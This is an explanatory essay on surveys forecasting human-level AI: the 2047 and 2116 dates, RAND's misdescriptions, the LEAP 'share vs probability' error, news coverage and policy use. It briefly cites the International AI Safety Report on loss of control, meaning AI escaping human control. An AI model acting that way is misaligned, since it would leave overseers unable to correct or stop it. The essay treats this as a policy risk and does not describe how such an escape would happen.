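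Expectations also affect investment and policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists reflexivity, the tendency of forecasts to shape what they predict, as a limit of current forecasting methods. It also says that models based on computing power "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI". More investment buys more computers and researchers, so forecasting an early arrival can help bring it about. The reverse happened in the AI winters, when disappointment after bold promises slowed the field.

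An early forecast can also lead people to delay the event it predicts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, and that it drew attention among AI researchers. In July 2026 the group proposed slowing research so that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would not arrive until 2040. If governments adopted something like this, the group's early forecasts would be wrong partly because people had believed them. HLMI might then arrive close to 2047, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 would look like good forecasters because of a policy that hardly any of them could have had in mind.

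## Which date gets quoted, 2047 or 2116

In the abstract of their journal paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every possible task by 2047 and, in the next sentence, a 50% chance that all occupations will be fully automatable by 2116. Their January 2024 preprint gave the same dates in the same order. AI Impacts also said in its blog post announcing the results that the two questions "got very different answers". Writers who quote only one date have therefore either left the other out or copied from someone who did.

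Both abstracts leave out two points that would help readers, that the two dates are hard to reconcile and that machines have to be cheaper than people as well as better. The preprint's abstract also omits the month when researchers answered, although the journal version, published 21 months later, opens with it.

Writers have faced the same choice since the first round. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey also reported a separate date for each question.

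### What eight works did with the dates

The eight works below came up in a search for the survey's dates. They show how writers use the two dates, but not how often they use them in each way, because the works are not a random sample. They include a reanalysis by Adamczewski and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND, a US policy research organisation, published in April 2026. Two are news items, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* and an article by DailyAI. The others are an online encyclopedia article and three contributions to forum debates about AGI.

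| Work | Kind | Dates given | Definition next to the date | Year of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Think tank | Both | Yes, with errors | Yes |
| Adamczewski | Independent analysis | Both, and a pooled date | Yes | Yes |
| DailyAI | News site | Both | Names only | Yes |
| PYMNTS, headline and opening | Trade press | HLMI only | No | No |
| Article on superintelligence | Encyclopedia | HLMI only, from the 2022 and 2024 rounds | Yes | Yes |
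| Post doubting early AGI | Sceptical | Both | Roughly | Yes |
| Comment doubting early AGI | Sceptical | FAOL only | Roughly | No |
| Reply to that comment | Advocacy of early dates | HLMI only, a 25% chance by 2032 | Roughly | In passing |

Of the eight short citations, the sceptical post's is the most complete. Its author gives the month of the fieldwork, both questions, and the 10% and 50% dates, and points out that machines able to do any task should be able to do any occupation. The author also considers all such forecasts guesses. Even this post leaves out the condition that machines must be better and cheaper than people.

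The encyclopedia article omits the 2023 round but gives 2042 as the HLMI date from December 2024. If that is right, the date moved five years earlier in 14 months. The article has no matching date for FAOL, so a writer who wants to quote both still has to use the 2023 round.

### How RAND describes the two questions

RAND gives both dates on the first page of its summary, which many writers don't do. But it says FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If this were true, FAOL would arrive only once businesses had put the machines to work.

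In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked only whether suitable machines "could be built" for every occupation, so an occupation counts even if nobody ever builds the machine. In 2023 AI Impacts kept the same wording and told respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption.

RAND's description resembles a suggestion in the preprint. Among the possible reasons for the gap, Grace and colleagues mention that respondents may have taken FAOL to require adoption, "contrary to the question wording". That is a guess about how people misread the question. RAND presents much the same idea as what the question asked. (It cites the journal version, which doesn't include the suggestion, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.)

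RAND's second error is its description of HLMI in the chapter on forecasting methods. The summary correctly defines HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, but the chapter contrasts FAOL with machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and cites the 2023 survey for the difference between the dates. The quoted wording comes from Müller and Bostrom, who coined the term HLMI for their 2012–13 survey, published as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. AI Impacts uses the same term for a much harder target.

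| | HLMI, as asked in 2023 | HLMI in RAND's methods chapter | FAOL, as asked in 2023 | FAOL in RAND's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much work | Every task | Most professions | Every occupation | All labor |
| How well | Better than human workers | As well as a typical human | Better than human workers | Not stated |
| At what cost | More cheaply | Not stated | More cheaply | Not stated |
| In use? | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

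The 69 years between the dates are puzzling under the definitions that respondents saw, but not under RAND's. RAND's definitions make HLMI easier to reach, because machines need only match a typical person in most professions, and FAOL harder, because businesses have to adopt machines for everything. A long wait between those two events is what anyone would expect. RAND also describes how productivity gains from electric power came two to four decades after American factories adopted it, which makes a long delay seem even more natural.

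The gap between 2047 and 2116 is not evidence of a delay between when machines can do the work and when they have taken it over, because neither question was about how quickly anyone would adopt the machines. A reader who assumes such a delay could draw the dangerous conclusion that governments have about seventy years to help workers adjust.

RAND also explains the gap in two incompatible ways. In a footnote to the summary, it attributes the 69 years to different definitions and says that framing effects "within the same definition" move dates by only 10 to 15 years. In the methods chapter, it uses the same 69 years as its example of a framing effect. If the gap comes from different definitions, researchers could still have clear views about both events, but a framing effect of 69 years would suggest that many had no settled view of either.

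The appendix gives only 2047. It is the last in a series of survey results that RAND says shows "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates". The series starts with Müller and Bostrom's date of around mid-century and then moves to 2061, from the 2016 ESPAI, so the first shift is to a later date. One likely reason is that the definition became harder to meet, though the two surveys also asked different groups of people.

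*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports a survey that reused Müller and Bostrom's question, and the median date from its 200 AI experts was 2061. ESPAI's 2016 date for HLMI was also 2061. The two surveys used the same name for different events, so a reader comparing only the dates could easily assume that the results agree.

RAND says language models drafted most of the text, and people reviewed it and checked every citation. It lists "conflated distinct concepts" among the faults that reviewers corrected in the drafts. It is unknown whether a model or a person introduced these two errors. Checking that a cited paper exists and contains the number 2116 would not catch either one, because the numbers are correct but misdescribed. A reviewer would have to compare the descriptions with the questionnaire. RAND is confident that any remaining errors don't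 materially affect its conclusions. That is probably true of its main advice, which is to prepare for a range of futures.

### Reasons to prefer 2047

The HLMI question got 1,714 answers and the FAOL question got 774, but this is a poor reason to prefer the HLMI date. AI Impacts decided how many people saw each question, partly according to how important it considered the question. The 774 answers are also enough for this comparison. Judging by their spread, chance would typically move the FAOL date by about four years, far less than the 69-year gap between the two dates.

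A better reason to quote 2047 is that it is closer to other forecasts, including the 19 years that AI Impacts gets by extrapolating from researchers' reports of progress in their own areas. An older survey by another team, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), also supports the earlier date. It covered people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years it could automate 99% of them. Fifty years from the survey is 2068, which is much closer to the HLMI date from ESPAI's 2016 round (2061) than to the FAOL date (2136).

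But 99% of tasks is still not all of them, and in those answers AI takes another 25 years to get there from 90%. If each further tenfold cut in the share left to humans took as long, AI could do 99.9% of tasks after 75 years and 99.99% after 100. So a date around 2116 is not absurd for someone who takes "all" literally. The HLMI respondents may have read "every task" as "nearly every task", while the FAOL respondents, who had just been thinking about the last job to be automated, may have taken "all" literally.

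Agreement with other forecasts is also a strange reason to choose a survey result, because people usually consult AI researchers to learn something other forecasters might have missed. If a writer keeps whichever of the two dates is closer to the other forecasts, the survey can only confirm what the writer already thought.

The best argument for 2047 comes from elsewhere in the same survey. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, and Grace and colleagues report a median answer of 60%. If HLMI arrives in 2047, such AI is therefore more likely than not by 2077. Yet FAOL, which requires machines only to be better and cheaper, has a 50% date 39 years after that. Researchers seem quite willing to imagine machines taking over whole professions this century when the question starts from HLMI. (The wording may influence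 these answers too, since respondents have to assume that machines can already do every task.)

Writers also have a practical reason to quote 2047. AI Impacts asks about the effects of advanced AI in terms of HLMI, including whether its long-term effects will be good or bad. A writer who quotes those answers and wants to say when HLMI might arrive needs the HLMI date, because 2116 comes from a different question.

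### Reasons to prefer 2116

The FAOL respondents had worked through concrete occupations before they gave a date, so they were less likely to overlook the hard parts. But the same exercise may also have biased them towards a late date. It is a good reason to take 2116 seriously, but only weak evidence that 2116 is more accurate than 2047.

The FAOL date also has fewer conditions attached, since it does not assume that science continues without major disruption. A planner who worries about wars, pandemics or a halt to AI research may prefer a date that allows for them. Both abstracts state this condition, but writers who quote 2047 can easily leave it out, and neither RAND nor DailyAI mentions it beside the date.

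The strongest reason to include 2116, whether or not it is right, is to show readers that researchers' dates change by decades when the question changes from tasks to occupations. Without it, they will take 2047 for a fairly firm opinion and may change their own estimates too much. A reader who sees both dates learns less about when human-level AI will arrive, but gets a much better idea of how far to trust either one.

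There is seldom a good reason to quote only one date, since including the second takes about a dozen words. A writer who has room for only one should probably choose 2047, because of the answers about professions, and should explain that it refers to feasibility.

The choice matters less when planning for early arrival. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, so these dates are ten years apart, while 2047 and 2116 are 69 years apart. The relative gap is still nearly as large. Counting from 2023, the wait for FAOL is 3.5 times the wait for HLMI at the 10% dates (14 years against 4) and 3.9 times at the later dates (93 years against 24). But a ministry that needs fifteen years to change its schools would have to take both 10% dates seriously, because both fall within that time.

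### Whether people choose the date that suits them

Some critics of early AGI forecasts argue that people drop later dates such as 2116 without finding any fault in them, because earlier dates help their case. They suspect that forecasts of AGI within a few years spread further than forecasts for the next century because they are more exciting, and that people who mix mainly with others who expect AGI soon rarely hear anything else.

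Sceptics can also be selective, quoting only the later date. In one debate about whether AGI would arrive by 2030, a sceptic cited the survey for a 50% chance of automating all human jobs by 2116 and did not mention 2047. The person who replied quoted a 25% chance, from the same survey, that AI could do all tasks better than a human by 2032. The two dates were 84 years apart, but they were for different questions and different probabilities, and neither person gave the other's date for comparison.

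The sceptic also attributed 2116 to "the median expert", and RAND calls 2047 a median. Both dates come from averaging everyone's probabilities, not from a median respondent. Among people who answered in years, the median date for FAOL was 2093, so attributing 2116 to the median expert is enough to make the typical respondent seem over twenty years more cautious.

We can't tell from these eight works which side is more selective. Three give only an HLMI date and one gives only the FAOL date, but a different search could have reversed that. Writers can also quote just one date without bad faith, since a headline has room for one number, 2047 comes first in the abstract, and "every task" sounds more like what most people mean by human-level AI than "all occupations" does.

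A fair test would use a random sample of a few hundred works that cite the survey. One group of readers would judge, with the survey dates blacked out, whether each author wanted to persuade people that AGI was near or far. Another group would record which dates each author gave. If authors on each side mostly left out the date that didn't suit them, the critics and their opponents would both be right. If nearly everyone quoted 2047 whatever their opinion, habit would explain the choice better than motive.

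### What a short citation needs

Adamczewski recommends never reducing the survey to a single year. In his own short version, he pools the answers to the two questions and says that experts consider it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. This conveys the uncertainty well enough that readers can't mistake it for a precise prediction. But it hides the gap between the two sets of answers, and no respondent was asked the combined question.

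It is better to keep the questions separate and add the range of individual answers. This takes two sentences:

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued undisrupted. Researchers asked instead about every occupation gave a 50% chance only by 2116. Individuals disagreed widely. Among those who answered in years, the middle 70% put the 50% point between 7 and 50 years away for tasks, and between 20 and 200 years away for occupations.

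## How news media report the surveys

Far more people hear about the surveys from the news than from the papers. The paper on the 2016 round was one of the most discussed papers of 2017, and Grace and colleagues list the BBC, Newsweek, New Scientist, MIT Technology Review, Business Insider and The Economist among the outlets that covered it. The stories below are individual cases, so they show what headlines can leave out of a paper's results, but not how often this happens.

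### How a 50% chance became a date

Grace and colleagues left out some of the probabilities in the abstract of their 2017 paper, before any journalist was involved. They report a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years and of automating all jobs within 120, but give no probability for single activities. They write that researchers "predict" AI will outperform humans at driving a truck by 2027, although 2027 is only the year when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

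Business Insider's story, which the World Economic Forum republished on its website, went further. Weller and Gould (2017), in *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*, tell readers not to expect a human behind the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027, or human hands performing delicate surgery by 2053. AI Impacts had asked only when machines would be able to do such work, and the story treats an even chance of that as a certainty that machines will be doing it. The photo caption is more cautious than the headline, saying that robots "could be capable" of outperforming humans within 50 years.

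The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. That forecast was about what machines could do, so counting human drivers can't show whether it was a good one. But people still drive most trucks in December 2026, so anyone who remembers the story will probably think the researchers were badly wrong.

KUOW, a public radio station in Seattle, mixed up the questions about tasks and jobs. In *Companies are programming humans 'out of the equation'*, it introduces an interview by telling readers that robots will be able to perform jobs better than people by 2060, and that millions could eventually be out of work. The year 2060 fits the answer about tasks, but the paper's date for jobs was about 75 years later. KUOW's claim therefore matches neither of the researchers' answers, unlike reports that quote only one of the two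 dates.

### Extinction takes the headline

When AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, most of the attention went to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, rather than to the dates for human-level AI. Scientific American describes that month's headlines as variations on that claim.

*AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024), from the Minnesota television station FOX 9, reports that almost 58% of respondents gave a 5% chance to "human extinction and other AI related outcomes". The survey question was about *extremely bad* outcomes, with extinction as an example. FOX 9's wording omits "extremely bad", so it could cover any outcome of AI. FOX 9 also says the findings appeared in New Scientist, so it may have relied on that magazine's story rather than the preprint.

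On the same day, the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) replaced the survey's term, HLMI, with the more dramatic "superintelligence". That word usually means AI far beyond human ability, which AI Impacts treats as a separate step that respondents did not consider certain even 30 years after HLMI. Calling HLMI smarter than humans is fair, because it has to beat people at every task.

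AI Impacts concedes in the *FAQ* that the word "extinction" is a problem. Its survey questions also cover outcomes such as permanent and severe disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other catastrophes in mind. Nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying, so a headline about extinction can mislead even if the number is right.

Reporting of the arrival date was uneven. Allwork.Space's *AI experts predict 50% chance that AI will automate all human jobs* (2024) gives 2116 in its headline, but its opening describes widespread job automation as "on the horizon". Further down it quotes the abstract, and so includes both the 2047 date and the condition that science continues undisrupted. But it wrongly places the lead researchers at the University of California. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give their affiliation as AI Impacts, which is based in the city of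 Berkeley. The mistake matters because some critics object to who funds AI Impacts, and a reader who thinks a university ran the survey has no reason to ask about that funding.

In *Katja Grace*, a TIME profile from September 2024, Pillay (2024) also keeps the condition about science, but writes "almost every task" where the survey has "every task". Pillay gives one date for human-level machines, a 10% chance by 2027, and calls this a decade earlier than the previous survey's estimate. The 10% date had moved by only two years, while the 50% date, which the profile doesn't mention, had moved by thirteen. A reader would think that researchers had suddenly brought the earliest plausible date forward by ten years, when most of the change was in their expectations for the middle of the century.

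Some coverage also misdated the survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Gizmodo reported in January 2024 that the researchers had conducted it in December, and thezvi put "December 2023" in the title of a commentary. The two-month error does little harm, and Gizmodo did quote the authors' warning that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth.

### The critics and the survey team's replies

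The researchers who complained to Scientific American that month blamed the questions more than the journalists. Thomas Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist, and that almost any answer to them could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He said it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems.

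Dietterich makes a good point about how to report the numbers. If someone thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever arriving, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the overall risk from HLMI is 2.5%. A headline that gives the 5% without saying that it assumes HLMI arrives doubles that risk. However, AI Impacts also asked, without assuming that HLMI arrives, how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or something similar, and the median was again 5%. The headline figure therefore doesn't depend on the questions he disliked.

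Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, and suspected that people with less email to answer, mostly junior researchers, were more likely to reply. Highly cited researchers did take part less often, which partly supports her suspicion. But citations had no significant effect on the dates people gave, so this probably did not change the survey's estimate of 2047 much.

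Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against that view, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. In the *FAQ* she adds that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. This is a reasonable defence of the answers but a weaker one of the choice of questions, because a team can pick topics that interest its funders and still measure opinion honestly.

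The survey is broader than its news coverage suggests. Respondents rated their concern about eleven harmful scenarios, including worsening inequality and rulers who use AI to control their populations. Half of them answered questions about such risks before the survey mentioned extinction. Journalists chose to lead with extinction, so van Erven's complaint about distraction applies at least as much to the headlines as to the questionnaire.

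### Old answers with a new date

The journal version of the 2023 survey came out in October 2025, giving news media a second occasion to report the results. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts explains that journal publication is "costly and slow", and that it had released the results more than a year earlier so that people could use them while they were fresh. Anyone who treats the journal date as the survey date will present two-year-old opinions as current. AI Impacts had already surveyed researchers again in December 2024.

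Grace and colleagues name October 2023 at the start of their abstract, so a careful reporter can avoid the mistake. But they also describe 2047 as thirteen years earlier than the previous estimate. In a story written in late 2025, that sounds like a recent change of mind, although it took place between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. It is unclear how many reports made this error. The opening of the PYMNTS item that put 2047 in its headline did not give the year of the answers, which leaves readers to assume that they are recent.

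Müller and Bostrom's much older survey also got a new date when it appeared on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, in August 2025. They had collected the answers in 2012 and 2013. The abstract gives those years, but a list of search results shows only 2025 beside the title.

Somebody looking for recent research that autumn could therefore have found two papers, dated August and October 2025, that seemed to confirm each other. Müller and Bostrom's paper gave a 50% date for high-level machine intelligence of around 2040 to 2050, and the other gave 2047. The similarity is a coincidence. The surveys were more than ten years apart, and although both used the term "high-level machine intelligence", Müller and Bostrom's definition was much easier to meet. A reporter could mistake the similar dates for confirmation, but no reporter is known to have done so.

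### How a share of votes became a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from LEAP. One question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Under "rapid progress", AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. "Moderate progress" was between the two.

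The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. It did not ask them how likely each scenario was. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

Bouchard (2025) posted *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* on an online forum within days. Bouchard's first objection was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and respondents could not choose "none of these". A report author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. But the author agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" when it presented the results.

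On 20 November Bouchard added a more serious objection, that the answers were estimates of how many colleagues would choose each option, not probabilities. A panellist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose "slow" will write 30%, whether they are barely confident of that share or almost certain. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal describes taking up the argument with the institute, which then corrected the report. Bouchard noted on 2 December that the institute had corrected its announcement as well as the report.

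The meaning of the 23% had changed at almost every step:

| Where the number appears | What the 23% is supposed to be |
|---|---|
| Question to the panel | The share of panellists who will choose "rapid" |
| Report's footnote, before correction | The probability that panellists will choose "rapid" |
| Report's main text, before correction | The chance that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario |
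| Institute's announcement, before correction | The chance of the rapid scenario |
| Gizmodo | The chance that technology leaders' timeline comes true |
| Report and announcement, after correction | The share of panellists who will choose "rapid" |

These quantities can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a probability of *p*. If it happens, 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The share the expert should expect is

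0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 23%, the expected share is about 36%. This is also the best answer, because the institute scores these forecasts by squared error, which rewards stating the average of the possible results. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. titotal works through a similar example.

An expert who followed this reasoning and answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If the expert expected just 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake, that chance would be 16%. Since the institute didn't ask panellists how reliable they thought their colleagues would be, nobody can work out from the published number what the panellists believed about AI.

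Few of the panellists are likely to have reasoned this way, also because the question was hard to follow. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what it was asking for. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it. If most panellists wrote down how likely they thought each scenario was, the original wording described their beliefs better than the corrected wording does. The corrected report describes the question accurately, but it is still unclear what the panellists meant by their answers.

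The institute asked indirectly because in 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who helps run LEAP, also told titotal that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so the error had no large effect on them. titotal accepts this, but points out that only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that the announcement had cited this one twice. The suggested remedy is to ask panellists directly for their probabilities and then add a question that can be scored. That seems clearly better, and would take respondents only a few more minutes.

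Gizmodo reported that experts gave the technology leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The institute itself had used the word "chance", but the panel was asked about the end of 2030, not about anyone's timeline. Dario Amodei's date was 2026 or 2027, so an expert could expect rapid progress by 2030 and still think his date far too early.

Gizmodo also added the word "only" and the headline's claim that the average expert "disagrees". Another editor could have used the same figure to report that experts saw nearly a one-in-four chance of AI curing cancers and outdoing every programmer within about five years. The story still has the wording from before the institute's correction.

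### Next to the company leaders

Gizmodo's story uses the survey mainly to contradict people more famous than the panellists. It begins with Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg before mentioning the panel. It names every executive it cites, including two sceptics, but the two panellists it quotes are anonymous.

This one story doesn't show that leaders' dates get more attention than surveys overall. The 2016 paper's high ranking doesn't show that surveys get more, because it compares the paper only with other papers. But leaders have an advantage because a chief executive can offer a new date in any interview, while a survey makes news when its results come out, perhaps once a year. Grace told Pillay that without the surveys, people would be more wrong about what AI researchers think, because the five loudest researchers on Twitter give quite a different picture.

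News reports also drop qualifications from leaders' predictions. Gizmodo reported that Musk predicted AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, but he had called this "increasingly likely". Even so, headlines usually report a leader's date more faithfully than a survey's. A date like "by 2026 or 2027" comes with no probability, second question or range of answers, so a journalist can easily print it in full.

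## How governments, parliaments and international assessments use the dates

Unlike most people who read a date for human-level AI in the news, governments may have to act on it, because a retraining scheme or a laboratory for testing dangerous models takes years to set up. The handful of documents discussed here show what a date can add to a policy argument and how experts who write for governments manage without one. They are too few to show how often ministries and parliaments quote the surveys.

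### Citing the survey but not the date

In November 2023, countries meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support an international assessment of the science of AI safety. Ninety-six experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the resulting *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) nominated its advisory panel. The experts wanted to inform policy but recommended no specific policies.

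They cite the 2023 ESPAI in a chapter on loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This worry has become more prominent, they write, partly because some researchers now think highly capable AI could arrive sooner than they used to believe. They give three sources for this, including the survey's January 2024 preprint and Bengio's own written statement to a US Senate forum. The passage gives no year or probability and doesn't mention when the researchers answered the survey.

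Leaving out the date does little harm here, because the claim is about which way opinion moved, and both the HLMI and FAOL dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The words "partly because" are harder to support, since the survey shows that researchers changed their dates but not that this made anybody more worried about losing control of AI.

The experts conclude that the evidence and expert opinion are consistent with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had listed the same three possibilities. Policymakers get a conditional statement instead of a date: AI capable of escaping human control is unlikely within several years unless progress is extremely rapid, in which case nobody can rule it out.

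In February 2026 the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, replaced these three speeds with four scenarios developed with the OECD.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on a computer | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
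| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, but mostly lags behind them at physical ones | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The writers consider all four paths plausible and assign no probabilities to them. They explain that experts largely disagree about which path is most likely, and that researchers can't reliably predict when AI will gain a particular ability.

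They do quote forecasts about narrower questions, and these are now badly out of date. One expert forecast gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, though that score may cover a somewhat different set of problems. In another forecast, from a pilot study, experts in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. The study appears to be METR's small pilot. If so, the 20% is the median of only eight answers, and an official can't tell that from the passage.

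The scenarios also look dated. In the first, progress stops soon after 2025, which is hard to reconcile with AI solving two Millennium Prize problems in autumn 2026.

Even the fastest scenario falls short of HLMI, because machines in it are still worse than people at most physical work. Yet the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and about 20% by 2031. Taken at face value, these answers give a nearly one-in-five chance that by 2030 AI will be more capable than in any of the four scenarios. The answers about occupations imply a chance of less than 10%, however, and people who answered about tasks may not have been thinking of physical work such as plumbing. Even writers who distrust a survey's dates can use it to check whether their scenarios cover what researchers consider possible.

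### What each use needs from a survey

A survey date can do at least four jobs in an official document, and they make very different demands on it.

| Purpose | Example | What the survey has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying attention | Explaining why loss of control deserves study | Whether informed people take early arrival seriously |
| Showing that experts disagree | Warning ministers not to rely on one forecast | How far real opinions differ |
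| Setting a planning horizon | Deciding when a programme must be ready | The early part of the probability curve |
| Supporting a specific measure | Strict safety rules that make sense only if AGI is near | The probability of arrival while the measure is in force |

Justifying attention to HLMI is the least demanding use of the dates. Even if HLMI doesn't arrive until 2080, it will have been reasonable in 2025 to study a possibility that many researchers took seriously. The headline date of 2047 is a poor choice for this purpose because it was 22 years away when the first edition came out, further ahead than most governments plan. The 10% chance by 2027 makes a better case, but only if it reflects something researchers believed and not just a number they wrote down because they were asked for one.

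The dates also needn't be accurate to show that experts disagree, but the differences have to reflect views about AI rather than different readings of the question. A survey can also show roughly how many experts hold each view, which official documents usually leave out. In the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, some experts argue that scaling up current methods could produce broadly human-level AI, while others argue that it needs conceptual breakthroughs. A minister might assume that the two camps are equal in size. In the AAAI survey, published a few weeks later, 76% of those who answered a similar question thought scaling was unlikely to be enough. That sample had its own problems, but readers learn more from a rough share than from "some" and "others". A share is also harder to misuse than a bare statement that experts disagree, which officials can quote to support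 either waiting or acting.

Officials need accurate numbers to set a planning horizon, and the 50% date is usually the wrong one to use. Suppose a government programme takes ten years to set up and has to be ready before HLMI arrives. If officials plan for 2047, the survey's 50% date, they can wait until 2037 to start, but the forecast gives them an even chance of being too late. To cut that chance to 20%, they would need the programme ready by 2031, so they should have started in 2021.

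| Acceptable chance of being too late | Start date, using HLMI | Start date, using FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2037 | 2106 |
| 20% | 2021 | 2041 |

Officials who accept a 20% risk are therefore five years late if AI Impacts asked about tasks, but have fifteen years to spare if it asked about occupations. They cannot base a planning horizon on a survey whose results depend this much on its wording.

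The 2026 edition looks ahead to 2030, a date based on its writers' analysis of trends in AI rather than on surveys. They found that computing power and data could keep growing, and algorithms improving, at recent rates until about then. After that, they found, AI's path becomes even harder to forecast. Stopping at 2030 is sensible for an assessment, but school curricula and pension systems have to last much longer.

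### Planning without a date

RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, gives both ESPAI dates, with errors in describing the questions, and then advises policymakers not to plan around either. RAND is not a government body, but it addresses this advice mainly to US agencies, Congress and national security officials. In a table of evidence about AGI's arrival, it rates the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust and any specific date as low. (By "robust" it means consistent and independent, not accurate.)

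RAND recommends that planners use forecasts to build scenarios, not to settle on a year. Governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11 without first agreeing how likely it is, and RAND thinks they should prepare for AGI the same way. The scenarios that deserve the most work are plausible, would have serious consequences, and would catch the government unprepared. At least some of them should have AGI arriving soon.

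Agencies should also decide beforehand what evidence would make them rethink their plans. RAND's examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on a plan that assumes AGI is far off. Different policies should also wait for different kinds of evidence:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | When AI shows a dangerous capability, even before its release |
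| Support for research, computing and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Help for displaced workers | When effects on jobs and wages appear, using systems that already exist |

The last row leaves less time to act than it seems to. RAND points out that unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for job losses before building them will leave workers unprotected. If AI automated many kinds of office work at once, retraining might still not help, because there might be too few new jobs.

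RAND also suggests asking forecasters how AI would progress under a particular investment programme or diplomatic agreement. Officials who hear only that an event has a 20% chance don't know whether anything they do would change that chance. RAND suspects that governments have made so little use of forecasts partly because forecasters seldom link their forecasts to policy choices.

RAND describes the risks of preparing too little and of acting too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare in the 2020s and it arrives in 2050, they will have paid early for expertise and testing that are useful anyway. But rules that come too soon can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source developers and deter an amount of research that nobody will be able to measure.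 RAND also warns that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

RAND recommends that governments start with measures that help in every scenario: technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and international forums. RAND also wants officials to then say openly which of their other policies depend on when AGI arrives. For example, strict near-term safety requirements depend on AGI being close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it being further away. The other five recommendations aim to improve forecasts by involving a wider range of disciplines, checking influential models independently, developing new tests of what AI can do, speeding up monitoring, and having AI companies better track how much of their own research AI does.

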